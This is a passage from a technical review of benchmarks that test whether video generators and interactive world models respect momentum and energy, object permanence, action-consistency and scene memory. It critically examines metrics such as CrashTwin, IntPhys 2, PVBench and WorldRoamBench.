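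A ball that hangs motionless in the air also has constant energy, so Tragoudaras and colleagues give a score of zero to clips with almost no motion. They also give zero to clips in which objects vanish or multiply. The share of clips with either fault, which they report separately, was above 45 per cent for LTX-Video and PyramidalFlow, which often produced still scenes. Veo 3 and Kling rarely froze the scene but more often duplicated or lost an object.

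Real recordings scored at least 0.90 on conservation and at least 0.96 on the equations of motion. Wan 2.1 had the highest combined score of any generator, 0.66, but this version received both the first and last frames, so it only had to fill in the motion between them.

The conservation score is especially weak for collisions because it uses the best-scoring quarter of each trajectory, which can lie entirely before or after the impact. Momentum is then constant even if the collision was impossible. The researchers also scored the whole trajectories, which lowered Wan 2.1 to 0.59 but hardly changed the ranking of the generators. On this stricter score, Cosmos-Predict2 got 0.51 when given several opening frames and 0.41 when given one.

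Three people rated 42 of the generated clips. Their ratings correlated with the equation-of-motion score (rank correlation 0.768) but not significantly with the conservation score (−0.157). Tragoudaras and colleagues conclude that people can see whether motion looks right but can't detect a change in energy or momentum. That is plausible, because an error in the worked example would be hard to spot by eye. Real recordings get high conservation scores, so the measure rarely reports faults that aren't there, but with only 42 clips rated, it could also be missing faults that people do see.

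An AI judge cannot replace these tests. When the researchers gave their real recordings to the judge that Bansal and colleagues had trained for VideoPhy-2, it passed 23.6 per cent of them and none of the collisions.

### Car crashes

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Physics-Grounded Benchmark for Multi-Agent Dynamics in World Models*, apply conservation tests to crashes between vehicles. Their benchmark, CrashTwin, has a test set of 300 crashes from a driving simulator and 44 from real footage. They tested commercial generators on a smaller set of 116. For simulated crashes, they take vehicle masses from the simulator, and for real ones they use a typical mass for each type of vehicle.

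Software reconstructs each vehicle's path in three dimensions and compares the quarter of a second before the impact with the quarter of a second after it. The momentum error is the size of the change in total momentum, divided by the sum of each vehicle's mass times its speed before the crash. The energy error is the relative gain in kinetic energy, and it is zero if energy is lost. CrashTwin also measures angular momentum, the momentum of spinning, and checks whether each vehicle keeps its identity. A car that the software recognizes as the same object throughout gets an identity score of 1. If it seems to be one car for 80 per cent of the frames and another for the rest, the score is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

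| Source of the clips | Momentum error | Energy error | Identity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference footage | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Cosmos-Predict2 14B | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Hailuo 2.3 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Seedance V1 Pro | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Wan 2.1 14B | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Cosmos-Predict2 2B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Wan 2.2 5B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
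| SkyReel 1.3B | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.67 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that generators are better at keeping vehicles recognizable than at making them exchange momentum correctly. In one clip from Veo 3.1, two vehicles almost stop on impact and then speed up again. In one from Hailuo 2.3, a truck suddenly lines up with the car it has hit, and its sideways momentum disappears.

The averages are much harder to interpret, because a clip in which the vehicles never touch gets an error of 1.0 on every collision measure. If two thirds of Veo 3.1's clips showed no contact and the rest scored as well as the reference footage, its momentum error would be ⅔ + ⅓ × 0.31 = 0.77 and its energy error ⅔ + ⅓ × 0.25 = 0.75, the same values as in the table. SkyReel's two errors could be explained the same way if 93 or 94 per cent of its clips showed no contact. Missed collisions could therefore account for most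 of the differences between generators, and the leaderboard doesn't separate them from collisions with bad physics.

A check on tyre friction also suggests that SkyReel produced few collisions to correct. When the researchers subtracted the most momentum that friction could have removed, the error fell by 0.117 for the larger Cosmos model but by only 0.013 for SkyReel.

The reconstruction also adds errors. For a set of simulated crashes, the momentum error was 0.08 when calculated from the simulator's data and 0.27 when reconstructed from the video. The energy error rose from zero to 0.21. Reconstructed speeds were off by about 4 metres per second, in crashes where the vehicles approached at 7 to 14 metres per second. Chen and colleagues argue that these errors are too small to explain the gaps between generators. Still, because of them, a moderate error in any single clip is weak evidence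 of a violation.

### Why collisions are harder than still water

Each frame of settled liquid in a tube can be judged on its own, so a generator can get every frame right by reproducing how such liquid usually looks. After a collision, the correct velocities depend on the objects' masses and earlier velocities, which no single frame shows. The momentum of the two objects must also change at the same moment, by equal and opposite amounts. Hard balls touch for much less than one frame, and a model such as Cosmos 3, which compresses time by a factor of four, may have to represent the approach, impact and rebound in a single block.

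Gao and colleagues suggest that generators have difficulty coordinating a sequence of changes over time. Contact alone doesn't seem to be the problem, since several generators did well on the bouncing ball, where the floor stays still and the generator only has to reverse one object and reduce its height. The low momentum scores in *Principia* came from collisions in which a second object also had to move. Generators can also fail without contact. Four of the ten lowest-scoring experiments in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* involve melting ice, where the generator has to carry out several changes in order and keep track of the water.

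Tragoudaras and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for the better results on rolling and sliding, which is that the training data probably contain more of both. If so, training on collisions should help. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller Cosmos model on crash videos, with added training objectives for momentum and energy, and its momentum error fell from 0.89 to 0.65. But a missed collision counts as an error of 1.0, so the model may have learned mainly to make the vehicles hit each other. Comparing the momentum error before and after training, using only clips where the vehicles touch, would show whether the model had also learned how momentum passes between them.

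## Do hidden objects continue to exist?

A ball that rolls behind a sofa still exists while it is hidden. To show it coming out the other side, a video model has to generate a ball of the right size, colour and speed, even though the frames just before show only the sofa. OpenAI said Sora could often maintain this kind of object permanence, but offered only a few clips as evidence.

Most of the systematic evidence comes from tests in which researchers give a model two finished clips, one possible and one impossible, and measure which one it predicts worse. These tests can show whether the model recognises an impossible event, but they don't measure whether it can generate possible ones, which a simulator also has to do.

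### A method from infant research

Infants can't say what they expect, so psychologists measure how long they look at things. In a method called violation of expectation, they show an infant two similar scenes, one of which contains an impossible event. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen, but when the screen comes down, the ball is gone. If infants look longer at the impossible scene, psychologists take this as a sign of surprise. An infant may simply find one scene more interesting, though, so experimenters reduce this problem by first letting the infant get used to ordinary versions of the scene.

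Computer models have similar preferences. An empty floor is easier to predict than a floor with a ball on it, so a model might do badly on any clip that ends with a ball. The IntPhys benchmark deals with this by using sets of four videos, a design that Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*, kept for its successor. A set that tests permanence could look like this:

| Before the screen hides the floor | After the screen comes down | Event |
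|---|---|---|
| ball | ball | possible |
| ball | no ball | impossible |
| no ball | no ball | possible |
| no ball | ball | impossible |

Each ending appears once in a possible video and once in an impossible one. A model that always gave a higher surprise score to the video ending with a ball would get the first pair wrong and the second right, so it would score 50 per cent, the same as guessing.

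### How researchers measure a model's surprise

For a model that predicts what comes next, surprise is the size of its error. The software gives the model a few frames, compares its prediction with what the video actually shows, and moves along the clip. At each moment t the surprise is

Sₜ = ‖predicted − actual‖

and the clip's total surprise S is the average of these values. The pairwise accuracy is then

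accuracy = (pairs in which S(impossible) > S(possible)) / (all pairs)

Most video generators work differently, because they remove noise from a whole clip at once. Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues (2025), in *LikePhys*, therefore add noise to a finished clip x and have the generator estimate what they added. If e is the true noise and ê the estimate, the loss is

L(x) = average of ‖e − ê‖²

over ten noise levels. Training reduces this same error, so a low loss means roughly that the model considers the clip probable. Both clips in a pair get the same noise, so that luck doesn't decide the comparison. Yuan and colleagues report the share of comparisons in which the possible clip has a loss at least as high as the impossible one. Subtracting this error rate from 100 per cent gives the accuracy.

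### Predicting features or pixels

The most impressive results come from V-JEPA, a model from Meta that produces no pictures. One network, the encoder, turns video into features, which are lists of numbers that describe its content. During training, a second network receives the features of only part of a video and predicts the features of the rest. Because the two networks learn together, the encoder can discard unpredictable details. A small misplaced ball hardly affects the error when a model predicts pixels, but it can affect the error more when a model predicts features.

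In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested V-JEPA on three benchmarks without training it for the task. It scored 98 per cent on the public part of IntPhys (about 360 simulated videos), 66 per cent on GRASP (about 4,000 simulated videos) and 62 per cent on InfLevel-lab, which uses real recordings. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and two language models that accept video did only slightly better than untrained networks.

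The researchers then tested each physical property separately, using five training runs of a smaller V-JEPA. For object permanence, its average accuracy was 86 per cent on IntPhys, 71 per cent on GRASP and 72 per cent on InfLevel-lab, while untrained networks scored between 51 and 54 per cent. On GRASP, V-JEPA was not significantly better than untrained networks at detecting when objects passed through each other or failed to react to a collision. Garrido and colleagues suggest that such interactions are rare in the training videos, or that the model receives too few frames per second to track them.

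They also trained V-JEPA on only 128 hours of unique video, repeated many times, and it still scored above 70 per cent on every property in IntPhys. They conclude that a system can learn such principles from ordinary video without built-in knowledge of objects.

That conclusion seems sound for IntPhys. The comparison between features and pixels is weaker, because it depends on a single pixel-predicting model with different training data. When Bordes and colleagues later ran Cosmos-4B, an early NVIDIA model, on IntPhys, it scored 85 per cent. They class Cosmos as a pixel model, although it predicts compressed video, because its compression is designed to be turned back into pictures. Garrido and colleagues say their results don't rule out intuitive physics in models that predict pixels.

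Their scores also show each model at its best, because the researchers varied how much of the video's opening the model saw before predicting and, for each property, kept the length that gave the highest accuracy. With one fixed length, V-JEPA's scores fell a little but stayed above chance.

### Harder scenes and longer gaps

IntPhys has very plain scenes, and V-JEPA had nearly reached full marks on it. Bordes and colleagues built IntPhys 2 with a game engine that produces realistic lighting, shadows and textures. In all 1,416 videos, each about ten seconds long, something goes out of view, either because an object covers it or because the camera turns away and back. Objects tend to stay hidden longer than in earlier benchmarks. Besides permanence, the videos test whether models expect objects to keep their shape, move along continuous paths and not pass through one another.

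For the main set of 1,012 videos, the table shows each model's best result over a range of settings. The researchers ran each model only once on the held-out set, whose answers they haven't published.

| Viewer | What it predicts | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | features | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | features | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
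| Cosmos-4B | compressed video | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| VideoMAEv2 | pixels | 59.4% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | an answer in words | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| People | a rating from 1 to 4 | – | 96.4% | 92.4% |

V-JEPA 2 got 97 of the 172 held-out pairs right. Someone guessing would do at least that well about one time in 20. On permanence, people scored 100 per cent with a fixed camera and 99 per cent with a moving one, while the best model scores were 64 and 68 per cent. The human scores are majority votes of three people, who had the harder task of judging each video on its own.

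The videos in IntPhys 2 are more realistic and more demanding on memory, so either could explain the drop. Realism seems the less likely cause, since V-JEPA 2 scored 59 per cent on the most realistic scenes and 54 per cent on those with simple backgrounds and coloured shapes. This comparison is rough, because the simple scenes make up only about 50 pairs.

Bordes and colleagues point to memory as a notable factor. The models they tested usually process 16 to 32 frames at a time. If 16 frames cover eight seconds, the model gets two frames a second, and a moving ball may cross much of the picture between them. A higher frame rate makes the motion clearer, but the same 16 frames then cover less time and may leave out the moment when the ball went behind the screen. A model that never receives the frames with the ball can't detect that the ball is missing, even if it has learned that hidden objects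 continue to exist.

### Surprise in video generators

Yuan and colleagues applied their noise test to nine video generators on IntPhys. On the permanence videos, HunyuanVideo picked the possible clip in 70 per cent of comparisons. The other eight scored between 41 and 57 per cent, which is close to chance given how few scenes the test has. HunyuanVideo's result is the best sign among the nine that a generator has learned something about hidden objects, but it is well below V-JEPA's 98 per cent.

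The main LikePhys test covers 12 scenarios, such as colliding balls, a swinging pendulum and water from a tap, but it isn't about hidden objects. HunyuanVideo again came first among the 12 generators, with an average accuracy of 56.4 per cent. Larger models generally did better, and most models improved when given more frames.

These averages are hard to interpret because the scenarios lack the balance of IntPhys's sets of four. In the scenario with a flag waving in the wind, six of the 12 generators rated the impossible version as more probable over 80 per cent of the time. Random guessing would give around 50 per cent, so something must have made the impossible clips easier to predict. Yuan and colleagues suspect a bias towards simplicity. In one kind of impossible clip, part of the flag freezes, and still cloth is easier to predict than fluttering cloth. The same bias could make a clip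 in which an object vanishes seem more probable, since plain background is easier to predict than the object.

### Following an object through a generated clip

When a generator makes its own clip, researchers have to work out whether an object that disappeared is hidden or has ceased to exist. If a ball rolls behind a sofa and doesn't come out, that isn't always an error, because the ball could have stopped there. Researchers therefore have to write a prompt in which the object comes back or the place where it should be is revealed.

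*PVBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes object permanence among the 25 physical properties it measures in generated videos. In its test scenes, an object moves away and comes back. A program called SAM 3 outlines the object in each frame, and the tracking software gives it an identity number. Another program estimates how far everything is from the camera, and a disappearance counts as legitimate if the object went behind something nearer. The software also counts how often the identity number changes, which can happen when an object comes back looking like a different one. A vision-language model, Qwen3.8-27B, also judges what the scene shows, and the clip gets a score from 1 to 5.

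Chen and colleagues tested six generators, once from text and once from a first picture, and made ten-second clips with each.

| Generator | Permanence score, from text | Permanence score, from a first picture |
|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.1 | 3.62 | 3.20 |
| Seedance 2.5 | 3.50 | 3.23 |
| MiniMax H3 | 3.33 | 3.06 |
| SANA-Video 2.0 | 3.31 | 3.29 |
| LingBot-Video | 3.20 | 4.69 |
| Wan 2.2 | 3.18 | 3.36 |

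Eleven of the 12 scores lie between 3.06 and 3.62, although the generators differ greatly in other respects. On PVBench's tests of behaviour and common sense from text, for example, Seedance scored 83 out of 100 and SANA-Video 39. Either these generators are about equally good at keeping track of hidden objects, or the measurement can't detect the differences between them.

The automatic score for object permanence may be unreliable, because it correlated only weakly with human ratings. Ten people rated 15 clips for each of the 25 physical properties. Across all the properties, their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the automatic scores, but for object permanence the correlation was 0.125, the lowest of any property. With only 15 clips, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.6, so the score may be useful or close to random. Chen and colleagues attribute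 their low correlations mainly to clips that the software skipped or in which it couldn't observe the property.

The tracking software can report a change of identity that didn't happen if it fails to recognise an object that turned round while hidden. It can also miss a real change if it accepts a similar object as the original. The results also depend on the software's settings. When the researchers raised SAM 3's confidence threshold for detecting an object from 0.10 to 0.50, the correlation with human ratings in their calibration test fell from 0.60 to 0.13. A generator that ignored the instruction to move an object out of the picture might still score well, because an object that never leaves keeps its identity and breaks no rule about hiding.

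LingBot-Video's 4.69 should be read with particular caution. In the runs that started from a picture, the software skipped 46 of the model's 951 measurements, more than for any other entry, and skipped clips don't count towards the average. PVBench doesn't report how many of the 46 were for permanence clips. Each property has around 20 clips, so a few missing ones could change the score noticeably.

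Adding a vision-language model doesn't remove the uncertainty. *PhysicalRealismBench*, from the AI company Reka, tested such models on 250 pairs of simulated videos that were identical except for one violation, such as an object vanishing. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 39.5 per cent on F1, which combines the share of violations it caught with the share of its alarms that were correct. When an object vanished near the edge of the picture, the models often answered that it had left the scene, even if it hadn't been moving towards the edge. They improved substantially when given the object's coordinates as text, which supports combining tracking with an AI judge, as PVBench does.

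Even a perfect score on these clips would be limited evidence of memory. A clip generator still has the frames in which the ball went behind the sofa when it draws the ball coming out, but an interactive model may have to retain information about the ball for minutes.

### Whether recognising and generating are the same ability

In a diffusion model, the kind of generator that LikePhys tests, the same network both scores existing clips and generates new ones. Its loss on a finished clip approximately measures the probability the model assigns to that clip, and the model generates clips according to the same probabilities. A perfect model would therefore never generate a clip to which it assigned zero probability.

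Recognition tests also have the practical advantage that the event always happens, as it does in IntPhys, whereas many generated clips leave it out. A wrong answer is therefore better evidence of what the model expects, because it is less likely to come from a failure to follow instructions. The sets of four clips in IntPhys rule out many visual short cuts, and the untrained networks' scores near 50 per cent show that V-JEPA's success comes from what it learned.

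Yuan and colleagues also have some evidence that the two abilities are correlated. They generated 120 videos with each model, had people rate the physics, and compared the resulting ranking with the ranking from the noise test. Kendall's correlation was 0.44, meaning the two rankings agreed on the order of about 72 per cent of the pairs of models. With 12 models, a correlation that strong would arise by chance about one time in 20. It may also arise because newer models are better at both tasks. The comparison included no scenes designed to test hidden objects.

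The main argument against equating a generator's pairwise score with how often it produces the correct ending is that a pairwise test compares the correct clip with only one wrong clip at a time. Suppose a screen comes down in front of a red ball and then lifts. There are ten wrong endings, including no ball, two balls, a blue ball and a cube, and the generator assigns the correct ending, one red ball, three times the probability of each wrong one. It would score 100 per cent on the pairwise test but produce the correct ending in only 3 of every 13 videos, or 23 per cent.

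Pairwise accuracy also ignores the size of the difference in surprise. On IntPhys's permanence videos, V-JEPA's average surprise was about 0.57 for impossible clips and 0.56 for possible ones. The gap is small partly because most of each clip is ordinary. When Garrido and colleagues used only the most surprising moment of each clip, the averages were 0.61 and 0.58. A small but consistent gap is enough to identify the impossible video in a pair, but it doesn't show that the model could work out for itself where the ball should reappear.

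The violations in these tests are often much cruder than the errors generators make. In LikePhys, the larger version of Wan 2.1 ranked the correct pendulum above the incorrect one in 87 per cent of comparisons, but the incorrect pendulums had rods that broke or weights that disappeared. A model could rank all of these flawed pendulums lower and still generate one that swings too slowly, as the generators in the *GAUGE* benchmark did.

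A high recognition score is therefore good evidence that a model has learned some regularity about objects, but it doesn't reliably predict how often the model's own videos will follow that regularity. A low score doesn't prove that the model hasn't learned it, because the model may not have had the frames it needed. Developers already treat recognition and generation as separate abilities when they add a second model to steer a generator or choose among its videos. Any improvement shows that the second model's predictions can help the generator, but not whether the generator could have recognised the errors itself.

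## Do interactive models obey actions and keep the same world over a long run?

Interactive environment models must meet two requirements, action-consistency and persistence, that a short clip barely tests. Suppose a user stands in a generated kitchen facing a red kettle, turns left, walks down a corridor and comes back. Action-consistency means the view changes as it would if the user made those movements in a real building. For example, the left key turns the camera left, and a wall stops anyone who walks into it. Persistence means the red kettle is still there when the user returns, even though it may have been off screen for a minute.

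A model can follow actions well but do poorly at keeping the same world. *WorldRoamBench* (Xu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 interactive models on runs of 10 to 60 seconds. In first-person view, LingBot-World, from the Chinese company Ant Group, scored 90.8 out of 100 for following actions but only 43.9 for memory. Genie 3 scored 76.3 for actions and 72.1 for memory.

### Recovering the actions from the video

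The most direct test of action-consistency is to replay a known sequence of key presses and check whether the camera in the video moves accordingly. Xu and colleagues use software to estimate the camera's path and infer, for every four frames, which keys would have produced that movement. Strict accuracy is the share of frames in which the inferred command matches the real one exactly. If the user pressed "forward" and the camera moved forward while also turning right, the frame fails the strict test but gets partial credit. A separate trajectory score compares the shape of the whole path with the shape the key presses should have produced.

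Genie 3 scored 88.8 for trajectory but only 62.0 for strict accuracy. Xu and colleagues explain that a late response and a later over-correction can cancel out over a whole path. The best open models were much more accurate from frame to frame, with LingBot-World reaching 91.2.

Some of that advantage may come from the controls. Genie 3 takes key presses, but the researchers had to convert the keys into exact camera positions at each moment for LingBot-World and several other models. *WorldMark* (2026) also translates its 15 standard action sequences for each model. Key presses alone don't explain Genie 3's result, though, because Matrix-Game 2.0 takes them too and reached 88.1.

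Neither measure checks whether the camera moves the right distance. Models move the camera by very different amounts in response to the same key, so Xu and colleagues make the comparison fairer by adjusting the ideal path to the distance each model covered. As a result, a model that turned 30 degrees whenever the command called for 90 could still get a nearly perfect score. Such a model would get the size of the effect wrong, as in the case of the ball that rolls equally fast after a gentle push and a hard one.

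The action tests also take place mostly in open spaces so that obstacles don't interfere. In separate tests, the researchers steered the models into walls and over edges and marked each run pass or fail. Genie 3 scored 61.5 on these first-person mechanics tests, and Happy Oyster, a closed model from Alibaba, scored 45.5. All ten open models scored below 8. Tencent's HY-World 1.5 moved forward when told to, even when something solid was in the way. It scored 87.4 for following actions and zero for mechanics.

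The zero may exaggerate the problem. HY-World 1.5 scored 41.2 on mechanics in third-person videos, where a character is visible on screen, but the researchers judged those videos differently. They had an AI judge inspect the event itself, whereas they judged first-person videos by the estimated camera path.

### Going out and coming back

*WorldCycle* (2026) describes another test, which needs no estimate of the correct path. The test gives the model a sequence of actions, then the opposite actions in reverse order. The camera should finish where it started, and each frame on the way back should match the corresponding frame on the way out. The first pair that doesn't match shows roughly where the error began.

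In *MIND*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026) used ten such paths. On one, the camera was supposed to move left and then right. Matrix-Game 2.0 stayed still during the first command and ended up far to the right of its starting point. The researchers' own model, MIND-World, moved left correctly but didn't get back to the start.

This test misses errors that are the same in both directions. If a model turns 80 degrees left when it should turn 90, and then 80 degrees right, it ends up facing its original direction. A model that swapped left and right would also pass, as would one that ignored every command and showed a still picture. *WorldCycle* therefore includes closed loops that don't retrace the same path. Four turns of 80 degrees around a square leave the camera 40 degrees short of a full turn. The benchmark also repeats a loop several times, and runs two different loops in a row to see whether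 the error from the first makes the second less accurate.

### Changing one thing and comparing the outcomes

The intervention reading requires more than a correct camera path, because an action can also change what happens in the scene. *What-If World* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 319 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair describe the same scene but differ in one physical detail. In one pair, a van drives beside the user's car at the same speed, and the car then either brakes or accelerates hard. The prompts don't state which vehicle ends up ahead.

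The starting pictures are frames from just before the action begins in real driving videos and recordings of robot arms. Three of the six kinds of change alter the action's position, force or timing. The other three alter the surroundings: surface friction, materials or weather, and obstacles. Changing the surroundings sometimes required editing the starting picture, for example by adding snow to a road.

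Cai and colleagues generated one video per prompt with each of nine generators. An AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, first assessed each video on its own and then compared the two videos in each pair. A pair could pass four checks: the actions differ as requested, the motion is the same until the change and then diverges plausibly, the backgrounds match, and the final outcomes differ in the direction physics predicts. The paired average is the mean of the four pass rates.

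| Generator | Average for single videos | Actions differ | Motion diverges correctly | Backgrounds match | Outcome correct | Paired average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine | 69.0% | 49.2% | 42.6% | 69.7% | 45.1% | 51.7% |
| Veo 3.1 | 68.9% | 48.0% | 40.1% | 70.5% | 44.8% | 50.9% |
| Seedance 2.0 | 69.5% | 41.7% | 28.8% | 64.9% | 32.0% | 41.8% |
| Kling 3.0 | 62.0% | 34.8% | 23.8% | 74.9% | 21.0% | 38.6% |
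| Cosmos-Predict2 2B | 50.8% | 25.1% | 18.8% | 73.0% | 14.7% | 32.9% |
| Seedance 1.5 | 52.7% | 32.0% | 20.7% | 51.1% | 26.0% | 32.4% |
| Wan 2.2 5B | 46.1% | 22.3% | 14.1% | 60.2% | 17.2% | 28.4% |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 51.7% | 20.4% | 12.2% | 64.9% | 10.7% | 27.0% |
| CogVideoX1.5-5B | 34.2% | 18.2% | 10.7% | 50.8% | 11.3% | 22.7% |

The paired average makes the weaker generators look better than they are. A generator that ignored the difference within a pair and made the same video twice would match the backgrounds perfectly and fail the other three checks, so it would average 25 per cent. Three of the four open generators score within four points of that. The outcome column better shows whether a model predicts the effect of a change, and every generator gets fewer than half of the outcomes right.

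Cai and colleagues emphasize the gap between the single-video and paired scores, which they call a "contrastive bottleneck". They mean that two videos look convincing separately but fail to differ as they should. This failure is rarer in their data than the gap suggests. Only 314 of the 2,871 generated pairs passed every single-video check, and about 26 of those (8.3 per cent) had the wrong outcome. Most wrong outcomes came from pairs in which at least one video already had a visible fault, often because the requested action never happened.

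Much of the gap also arises because the paired score requires two successes instead of one. Grok Imagine carried out the requested action in 69.2 per cent of single videos. If its successes were independent, both videos in a pair would show the right action 48 per cent of the time, close to its actual paired score of 49.2 per cent. The hidden failures still matter to anyone who compares actions in a simulator, but these generators more often fail to carry out the action at all.

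The nine generators produced correct outcomes most often when the force was changed, at an average rate of 40.4 per cent. The average was 30.9 per cent for changes of position, 23.9 per cent for materials, and between 14 and 16 per cent for obstacles, timing and friction. In one friction test, a generator covered the road in snow, but the car stopped in about the same distance as on a dry road. In a timing test, a robot closed its gripper before reaching a marker and picked the marker up anyway.

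Cai and colleagues suggest that generators respond more to visible cues than to hidden properties such as friction. Obstacles don't fit this explanation, because a traffic cone is visible in the starting picture. The wording of the prompts may matter more. "Brakes hard" describes the motion to generate, whereas the generator has to infer how an "icy road" changes the motion.

The judge checked only the direction of a difference, not its size. If a gently braking car should travel 20 metres farther than a hard-braking one, a video in which it travels one metre farther could pass. With only one video per prompt, the difference could also be due to chance. Running each prompt many times, as Pu and colleagues did with the falling pencils, would show how much changing the prompt shifted the odds. All the instructions were in text, so a failure may come from an error in processing the text. Using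 keyboard or robot commands would remove that ambiguity.

### Why errors grow

In ordinary training, a step-by-step model learns to predict the next frames from real ones. In use, it predicts them from frames it generated itself, which have slightly wrong colours, shapes and positions. It hasn't learned to correct such errors, so it may treat a blurred door frame as part of the scene and build on it. *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling* (2026), a survey, calls this build-up "compounding errors".

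A simple formula shows how much depends on whether the model corrects or amplifies its errors. Suppose each step adds an error of size ε and multiplies the existing error by a. After n steps, the total is

E = ε(1 + a + a² + … + aⁿ⁻¹)

If each step produces one second of video, a minute takes 60 steps. When a is 0.95, the model corrects a twentieth of its existing error at each step, and the total error after a minute is about 19ε. The total is 60ε when a is 1 and about 354ε when a is 1.05. After five seconds, the three models would be hard to tell apart, with totals between 4.5ε and 5.5ε.

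Limited memory causes a different kind of error. Attention, the operation that lets a model use its earlier frames, takes more computation as the number of frames grows, so developers limit how many frames it covers. MIND-World's window is 25 frames, or about one second at the benchmark's 24 frames a second. If the user looks away for two seconds, the original view is no longer in that window. Unless the model has stored that view elsewhere, it has to generate a new one, which may be sharp and realistic but missing an object that was there before, such as a kettle in a kitchen.

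The camera can drift as well. *Long-Horizon Audio-Visual Generation for Persistent Stories and Interactive Worlds* (2026), the developers' paper on JoyAI-Echo-1.5, reports a rotation error of 3.2 degrees on simple 60-second routes and 12 degrees on hard ones. A 12-degree error would put an object five metres away about a metre out of place.

### How scores change with length

Xu and colleagues report their first-person results separately for short runs (up to 15 seconds), medium runs (up to 30) and long runs (up to 60). The table covers the four models with the best overall scores on short runs. Lyra 2.0 is an open model from NVIDIA.

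| Model | Visual score, short → long | Action score, short → long | Memory, short | Memory, medium | Memory, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 3 | 68.0 → 64.5 | 77.3 → 77.2 | 80.1 | 72.2 | 61.8 |
| Lyra 2.0 | 73.8 → 64.6 | 92.2 → 89.3 | 73.7 | 69.5 | 53.9 |
| Happy Oyster | 69.2 → 63.4 | 88.7 → 87.0 | 67.1 | 62.7 | 41.3 |
| HY-World 1.5 | 72.6 → 57.2 | 93.7 → 77.4 | 77.2 | 67.6 | 38.1 |

Memory declines most in all four models. HY-World 1.5 nearly matched Genie 3 on short runs but lost half its memory score on long ones, a difference that a 15-second test would not have shown.

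Part of the visual decline comes from the way Xu and colleagues measure drift. They average the picture quality over every three-second stretch and calculate

D = (best stretch − worst stretch) / best stretch

A longer video has more stretches, so the gap between its best and worst tends to be larger even if quality only fluctuates. The researchers advise against comparing D between videos of different lengths, but it contributes to the visual scores in the table. A small D can also mean that the pictures were poor from the start, as JoyAI-Echo's developers point out about competing models.

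The main evidence for runs longer than a minute comes from *WorldProbe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), in which an AI agent steered ten open models through generated scenes for up to 180 seconds. The agent looked at the latest frames before choosing each camera movement, so it could turn before hitting a wall that didn't exist when the run began. Separate AI models rated picture quality and whether the objects and layout made sense.

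Picture quality and content changed at different rates. Matrix-Game 3.0's picture score rose slightly over time, while its content score fell by about 3 points a minute on a ten-point scale. LingBot-World 2.0's content score fell by about 0.9 points a minute, and AlayaWorld's fell by 5.6. The older models often collapsed suddenly, whereas the newer ones tended to settle at a lower but usable quality. The formula for accumulated error predicts this pattern if the newer models correct some of their errors.

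The scores are probably too high, because Wang and colleagues retried runs that ended too early up to three times, kept the longest attempt, and removed runs with severe visual faults before scoring. The average run lasted 40 to 60 seconds, depending on the model, and at most 27 per cent of any model's runs lasted more than a minute, so there is little evidence of how the models perform over the full three minutes.

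### Testing memory without testing steering

If a model returns the camera to the wrong spot, its last frame will differ from the first even if the scene itself is unchanged. Ye and colleagues' results probably include this positioning error. They gave their model the opening of a recorded walk and compared its continuation with the rest of the recording, pixel by pixel. In first-person view, the mean squared error was 0.109 without stored frames and 0.104 with them. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and a scene's pixels are spread evenly over that range, a blank mid-grey picture would have an error of 0.083. Errors this large are weak evidence about memory, because a slight shift of the camera can produce them.

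Xu and colleagues reduce the problem by comparing shapes instead of pixels. Their software splits the video where the camera turns back and reconstructs each half as a 3D point cloud. One score, retention, measures how much of the first cloud reappears in the second, and another measures how much of the second was already in the first. A missing kettle lowers retention, and an invented one lowers the other score. The combined score penalizes either error. But the clouds record only shape, so a red kettle that came back blue could pass. The test is also easier for a model that hardly turns the camera away than for one that moves it out of the room.

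*SceneMemBench* (Si, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) instead gives every model the same recorded footage, taken from 600 camera paths in 33 computer-generated scenes. Each model receives the recording up to a fixed point and generates only the camera's short return to an earlier view, which software compares with the true view. In a second test, with 60 cases, the model generates the whole run. Models can rank very differently on the two tests, so a model that does badly over a whole run may still have a good memory when its earlier frames are correct.

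The benchmark also separates returning to an earlier view from seeing the same place from a new position. The model may only need to reproduce a stored frame to return to an earlier view, but to show the kettle from the other side of the kitchen, it has to work out the kettle's size, angle and surroundings. Si and colleagues found that new views were generally harder. Wang and colleagues similarly found that models coming back from another direction sometimes generated an entirely different scene.

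Of the models that both *WorldProbe* and *WorldRoamBench* tested, LingBot-World and Matrix-Game 2.0 have the two lowest memory scores in each. The papers disagree about some other models, such as Matrix-Game 3.0, which ranks second of ten for memory in *WorldProbe* but seventh of 12 in *WorldRoamBench*.

Many revisit tests also assume that nothing changes while the camera is away. The scenes in *SceneMemBench* are static, as are those in *Learning to Retrieve* (2026), whose revisit tests use real footage of 300 scenes. A model that froze everything out of view would do well on static tests, but it couldn't predict that a pan of water left on a hot stove would be boiling when the user came back.

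### What the remedies leave unsolved

Developers can train a model on its own output so that it learns to recover from its errors. In Self-Forcing, the model generates a sequence during training, basing each frame on its own earlier frames, and is then trained to improve the result. In *LongForcing* (2026), researchers lengthened these training sequences from about 5 to 20 seconds. On 60-second runs, strict action accuracy rose from 42.9 to 85.2 per cent, and the drift in how attractive the pictures looked fell from 56.6 to 42.4 per cent. The worst three seconds of a run still scored over 40 per cent below the best on average.

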